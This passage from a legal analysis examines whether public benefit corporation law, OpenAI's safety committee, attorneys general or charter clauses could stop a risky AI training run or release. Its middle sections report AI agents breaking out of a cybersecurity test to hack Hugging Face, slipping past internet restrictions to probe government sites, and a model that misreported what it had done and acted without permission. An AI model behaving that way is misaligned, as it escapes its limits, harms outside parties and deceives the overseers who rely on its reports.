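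This is a much stronger power than a stockholder has, because the committee can act on a suspicion, without proving a breach, owning a stake or going to court. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who in October 2025 called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

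The remaining doubts concern the committee's capacity and the scope of its powers. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the committee consists of part-time directors. By September 2026 OpenAI had not named the second Foundation-only director it had promised within a year of the reorganization. The documents that define the committee's powers are not public. The memorandum expressly includes the power to halt a release but does not mention halting a training run, and it is unclear whether "mitigation measures" would include that.

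### Stopping without a court

OpenAI has stopped or slowed its own work several times since July 2026. It halted model development that month after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August it slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety testing. It did so because it had found that the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with the "critical" designation.

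Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes the company as promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the immediate cause was an agent that got through a gap in its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. A new monitoring system caught it within 15 minutes.

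Separately, OpenAI scrapped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more capable and less lazy than its predecessor, but in internal tests it was also more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI announced the decision on September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, where it would normally want to present something new.

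Jain presented the decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's own judgment, and Mint's account describes no role for the committee. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) praises the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not make it. The decision could also weaken a later stockholder suit, because the next time OpenAI's directors go ahead with a model, the company can cite its willingness to drop a finished one as evidence that they take the mission seriously.

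Stopping a release would also leave much of the danger in place. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, as Mint notes. The Hugging Face attack is the clearest example. On June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. A court order in those ten days might have prevented the attack, but no stockholder outside the company could have known to ask for one.

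After an incident, a plaintiff would have to show that the board had considered stockholders' financial interests in some decision about the tests. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of such incidents. But an accident is weak evidence of what directors were thinking, and employees seem to have made the important choices. As the attorneys general describe it, the rule binds the PBC's directors and the committee's members, not OpenAI's engineers.

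A stockholder might do better with a claim that the directors knowingly broke a law, but OpenAI's published policies make that difficult. Its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, provides for stopping further development when a model reaches what the policy defines as the critical level. In May 2026 the company published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's safety law and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls this document a watered-down version of the first and says it omits the commitment to stop. The California law penalizes a company for breaking the framework it publishes to comply with that law, but OpenAI's commitment to stop is in the voluntary policy.

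### Musk's suit

The best-known attempt to stop OpenAI in court is Elon Musk's 2024 suit, which was not based on the balancing duty. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money when it was only a nonprofit, alleged that it had broken its duties by abandoning its nonprofit commitment, as Latsonas recounts. He wanted to block the move to a for-profit structure, and later to undo it and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $134 billion in gains.

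In March 2025 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused Musk a preliminary injunction because he had not shown he was likely to win, but she offered him an early trial. OpenAI completed its reorganization that October, before the trial began. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

Musk's suit was not a balancing suit, because he did not sue as a stockholder of the PBC, which did not exist until more than a year after he filed. He claimed to be a donor whom a charity had misled, and he relied on the law of charitable gifts instead of section 365(a). The outcome therefore has no bearing on how a Delaware judge would read the mission-only rule. The refusal of an injunction is still a warning about timing, since the change he wanted to prevent was seven months old by the verdict. The suit was also useful because Kolter testified at trial about the committee's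 two delays, which the public might not otherwise have heard of.

### The attorneys general

Section 367 keeps public officials from bringing balancing suits, but at OpenAI they have another legal route through the nonprofit Foundation. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, and the Foundation exists to benefit all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that if the committee let a dangerous model go ahead for commercial reasons, the Foundation's directors would have broken their duties to the mission and the attorneys general could step in. California also has its memorandum, in which both sides agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

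A judge in such a case would probably order the Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, to use its powers over the PBC, because the Foundation made the agreement. The judge would not need to weigh stockholders' financial interests against anything. The officials would not need to own stock, but they would still have to prove that the committee had considered something other than the mission or had failed to do its job. The judge may also defer to the committee's view of a model's risks, much as a judge would defer to a board's.

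They may also hear of a dangerous launch too late. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its own rights, but it does not have to give notice of a new model. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, but at the pace of 2026 OpenAI could finish testing a model and release it between two meetings.

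## Would a different statute or charter make a stop order easier to get?

Copying another state's statute would not make a stop order much easier to get. Amending a company's charter could help more, but only if the new rule were definite enough for a judge to apply without weighing anyone's interests. Rivals and angry investors could also use such a rule to seek a stop order.

### The Model Legislation

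Many of the states that offer a benefit corporation follow the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation. B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies as good corporate citizens, drafted the Model and lobbied states to adopt it. Directors under the Model "shall consider" the interests of groups such as workers and customers, but Joo (2025) stresses in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* that they need not act in favor of any of these groups. Delaware's duty to balance seems to require a little more.

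A stockholder can enforce the Model's duties only through a "benefit enforcement proceeding". Prince reprints the governing section in *B Lab Statutory Model*. The table compares that section with Delaware's rule and with California's broader variant, as published on FindLaw.

| | Delaware | Model Legislation | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million of a listed company's stock | The company; holders of 2% of any class or series; holders of 5% of its parent | The company; any stockholder; any director; holders of 5% of its parent; anyone the articles or bylaws name |
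| Damages | Usually none from directors without a conflict | None from the company; none from directors unless the charter allows them | None from the company |
| Outside standard for reports | Optional | Required | Required |

The Model's ownership test would favor different stockholders than Delaware's. Because the Model counts shares of "a class or series" rather than of the whole company, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would apparently meet its test with a single share, the only one in its class. That share probably wouldn't help the Trust meet Delaware's test. Investors in private companies might also find the Model's test easier, since these companies usually issue a new series of stock in each funding round, and 2% of a small round can be a modest sum. An ordinary investor in Anthropic would be much worse off, because the Model has no $2 million alternative and 2% of the company's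 listed class would cost her billions of dollars. She would also need to have owned that much when the company did what she complains about.

California's rule would be far better for the stockholder. She would need only one share to sue, and a director who owns none can also sue, which Delaware does not allow. A company's articles can also give named outsiders the right to sue, so an AI developer could give that right to a university laboratory. California judges can make the company pay the plaintiff's legal costs if its failure to comply was unjustified, which would make a suit easier to fund.

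The Model also lets a plaintiff claim that the company itself failed to "pursue or create" a public benefit. She does not first have to prove that a director breached a duty, whereas in Delaware a suit against the company alone would probably fail. But she would have trouble using this claim to challenge a single AI model, because a company that had published safety research for years could easily show that it had pursued a benefit, even if its recent conduct was harmful. Joo adds that the duty to create a "general public benefit", which every company under the Model accepts, is so broad that nobody could violate it.

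The Model excludes damages, so a plaintiff who won could expect only a court order. This exclusion protects directors as well as the company, according to *Benefit Corporations* in Entrepreneurship Law: Company Creation. But the Model expressly incorporates the business judgment rule, as Joo points out, so a judge would start with the same deference to directors as in Delaware.

A statute could also supply evidence. The Model requires a listed company to appoint an independent "benefit director", who gives a yearly opinion on whether the company has served its public purposes and describes any failures. The Illinois statute creates the same office. An opinion that the company had neglected the public would greatly help a plaintiff, while a favorable one would help the defense. A benefit director who has to keep working with her colleagues may prefer to give a favorable opinion.

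The other feature is that the company must assess its overall social and environmental performance each year against a standard set by a third party. But nobody has to audit the assessment, and Joo found no penalty in the Model for filing an inaccurate report or none at all.

In more than a decade, the Model's benefit enforcement proceeding appears never to have produced an order of any kind. In *A Strong First Step*, the law professor Dorff (2025) remarked on the "complete absence" of reported opinions about how benefit corporations and PBCs govern themselves. *Drakes Landing* (2026) has since been the exception, but it is a Delaware case and so did not test the Model's procedure.

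### Making directors pay

Delaware's statute is among the most flexible, according to Delaware Lawyer, because it leaves so much for companies to write themselves. (A bill before the Maine Legislature, by contrast, forbids a company's articles or bylaws to limit or override the benefit corporation rules. That would probably doom a clause like OpenAI's mission-only rule.)

Section 365(c) of the Delaware Code normally keeps a failure to balance from counting as bad faith, but a company can give up that protection in its certificate of incorporation. Suppose Birch, the imaginary company planning a risky training run, had done so. If its directors approved the run without considering the danger to the public, they could owe damages, and Birch could not normally pay their legal costs.

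The clause would change the directors' liability but not the test for a breach, so the safe harbor would still protect directors who read the safety staff's report and voted for the run anyway. The clause also would not affect the court's power to issue an injunction.

The clause would help a stockholder seeking a stop order most at the start of her case, because directors who are likely to owe damages cannot fairly judge a demand to sue. But Birch would reply that a training run that has cost it nothing beyond the budget exposes nobody to a large award. The clause would therefore help her more after an accident than before one.

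It might also revive claims that directors failed in their duty of oversight, like the one against Blue Bell's directors over contaminated ice cream. Yosifon (2025), in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, reads section 365(c) as protecting PBC directors from liability for such failures whenever the oversight relates to balancing.

The clause would expose cautious boards to liability too. If the directors of Alder, the company that gave up sales to improve its safeguards, had forgotten to ask what the delay would cost, a stockholder could seek damages from them. A drafter could probably limit the clause to boards that neglect the public, though no court has considered whether section 365(c) allows that.

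Directors' insurance would become more expensive, and some people would refuse to serve. A founder with billions of dollars in the company would stay, but outsiders with good careers elsewhere would probably be the first to refuse, and a board most needs their disinterested votes.

### Reports and outside standards

Section 366(c) lets the charter or bylaws require a PBC to report on its public benefit more often than every two years, to publish the report, and to use an outside standard or obtain outside certification. These requirements would give a plaintiff better evidence. An AI company can release many models in two years, so a single report on all of them would come too late for most. If Birch had to publish an outside laboratory's findings more often, a stockholder could quote them in her complaint without waiting for a records request or a leak. A director who had not read them would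 also have trouble showing that she was informed.

A certificate's usefulness would depend largely on its standard. B Lab's certification requires 80 points out of 200, with no minimum in any category. Joo's main example is Nespresso, the coffee company, which won certification in 2022 although critics said its farmers earned poverty incomes. When asked which aspects of its suppliers' labor and environmental performance it had verified, Nespresso answered "None of the Above". An AI company could likewise earn its points from staff benefits and recycling without anyone examining its models, so a useful certificate would need a standard written for AI.

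B Lab's certificate also covers only a company's record at the time B Lab examined it. Dammann found that twelve of the nineteen PBCs that had been listed held the certificate, directly or through a subsidiary, but a certificate that Birch earned in March would give a judge little evidence about a model it trained in June.

If Birch failed to publish a report that its charter required, a judge could order it to publish. That order would not stop the training, because section 366(c) concerns what the company tells people, and Birch could keep training the model while it wrote the report.

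Heminway (2025), in *Foreword*, doubts that PBCs' current reporting and governance duties are worth their cost. At an AI company, a detailed public report could also show attackers where the safeguards are weak. False statements to investors can bring suits under federal securities law, and about a quarter of the listed PBCs that Dorff named in a 2024 book had faced securities class actions. Lawyers prefer these cases to balancing suits because they can end in damages for investors, but a court that finds a false statement will not halt a model because of it. After such a suit, the company's lawyers would make its next report vaguer.

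### A promise a judge can test

The clothing company Patagonia, a California benefit corporation, has a charter that commits it to a "Just, Equitable and Supportive Working Environment". In June 2024 it gave ninety customer-service workers 72 hours to choose between moving to another city and leaving with a severance package. Joo thinks that even if stockholders had sued, nobody could have proved a violation of words so vague. Patagonia also promises 1% of its annual net revenue to environmental groups, and a judge could easily check that promise against the company's accounts.

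The stated benefits of Anthropic and OpenAI resemble Patagonia's first promise. Fisch and Solomon want listed PBCs to adopt a more defined and enforceable statement of purpose. Dorff has suggested ways to define the trade-off between profit and purpose, such as setting a minimum level for each or a fixed ratio between them. An AI company might promise to devote at least a fifth of its research computing to safety.

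A more precise stated benefit would still be only one of the three interests directors must balance. Birch's board could consider the one-fifth promise, decide that competition made it too expensive this year, and claim the safe harbor. A rule that limits what the company may do would remove that choice.

Under section 102(b)(1) of the corporation law, a charter can limit the powers of the company and its directors, and under section 102(d) a provision can depend on outside facts, including another body's decision. Birch's charter could therefore forbid any training run above a certain size until a named laboratory had certified that Birch could measure the new model's dangerous skills. Birch's own staff have reported that they cannot reliably measure them. Without the certificate, the run would violate the charter, and the owner of a single share could sue to stop it.

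Of these changes, only this one would create a realistic chance of an order against the run itself, rather than just an order for another vote. It also has the most serious drawbacks. McDonnell (2025), in *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations*, warns that a company that commits itself to a measure tends to work on whatever the measure captures and neglect the rest. If the rule applied only to runs above a certain size, Birch might train a smaller model that was just as dangerous. The rule could also stop a harmless run because the laboratory was slow or had closed. A competitor could buy one share and sue in the week Birch's most important run was due to begin.

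Birch could fix a bad rule only by amending its charter, a slow process that takes a board resolution and normally a majority of the outstanding shares. The same process could remove a sensible rule, and a majority of stockholders may be quite willing to drop one that is expensive.

### Should the balancing duty be enforceable?

Dorff defends the weak duty. He concedes that PBC statutes are poor tools for enforcing a mission but thinks they are excellent at reinforcing one, because directors who have to consider the public may come to care about it and employees may hold directors to the mission. He argues that strong enforcement would burden companies with suits that were often meritless. If litigation overwhelmed the first companies to accept a public mission, few others would follow, and a handful of perfect companies would not change the economy.

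Dammann also thinks legislators should wait, but his reason is that companies are still learning. He found that sixteen of the nineteen PBCs used at least one meaningful signal of commitment, counting B Lab's certificate, extra votes for founders, and a supermajority requirement for giving up PBC status. Charters also tended to be stronger where the company's lawyers had taken a PBC public before. Founders' extra votes, though, protect a mission only while the founders believe in it.

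McDonnell thinks waiting does harm. He argues that the form exists so that sincere founders can prove their sincerity to investors, employees and customers by inviting them to sue if the company breaks its word. The invitation proves little if their suits are bound to fail. Founders who care only about profit can then adopt the form too, and when they disappoint people, the sincere companies also lose credibility. He would strengthen enforcement now and accept having fewer PBCs. Joo goes further and argues that the statutes create a "false impression of reform", since they leave directors free to follow their consciences or not.

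Yosifon's objection is the most directly relevant to AI. He expects directors with so much protection to take bolder risks. His example is a PBC that develops AI partly to protect the environment. Its board might decide that faster progress was worth calamitous local damage from the power needed for training, and stockholders would have even less power to slow it down than they would at an ordinary corporation.

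Dorff's fear that lawsuits would ruin young companies hardly applies to one worth more than a trillion dollars. His point about meritless suits is harder to dismiss, because the balancing duty protects stockholders' money as well as the public. If judges examined every trade-off closely, investors would sue to end a pause as well as to start one, and those who wanted to end it would probably be more numerous and better funded. Someone worried about reckless AI development might therefore prefer to keep judges deferential about balancing and to write a few definite prohibitions into the charter.

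McDonnell calls it "formidable and probably hopeless" to define more carefully how directors should weigh competing interests. He would rather change who does the weighing, by giving employees, customers and communities a part in decisions. Aguirre makes a similar proposal for PBCs that list their shares, grow past a certain size or are sold. These companies could bind themselves to put representatives of several groups on the board and to link executives' pay to social goals. Anthropic's trust also changes who does the weighing, but its trustees choose directors on behalf of humanity, and the affected groups don't elect anyone.

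Anthropic or OpenAI could amend its charter at any time to add a definite prohibition, but the amendment would largely restrain the same people who would have to approve it. Either company would need its board's support and, in practice, the support of the founders at Anthropic or the Foundation at OpenAI.
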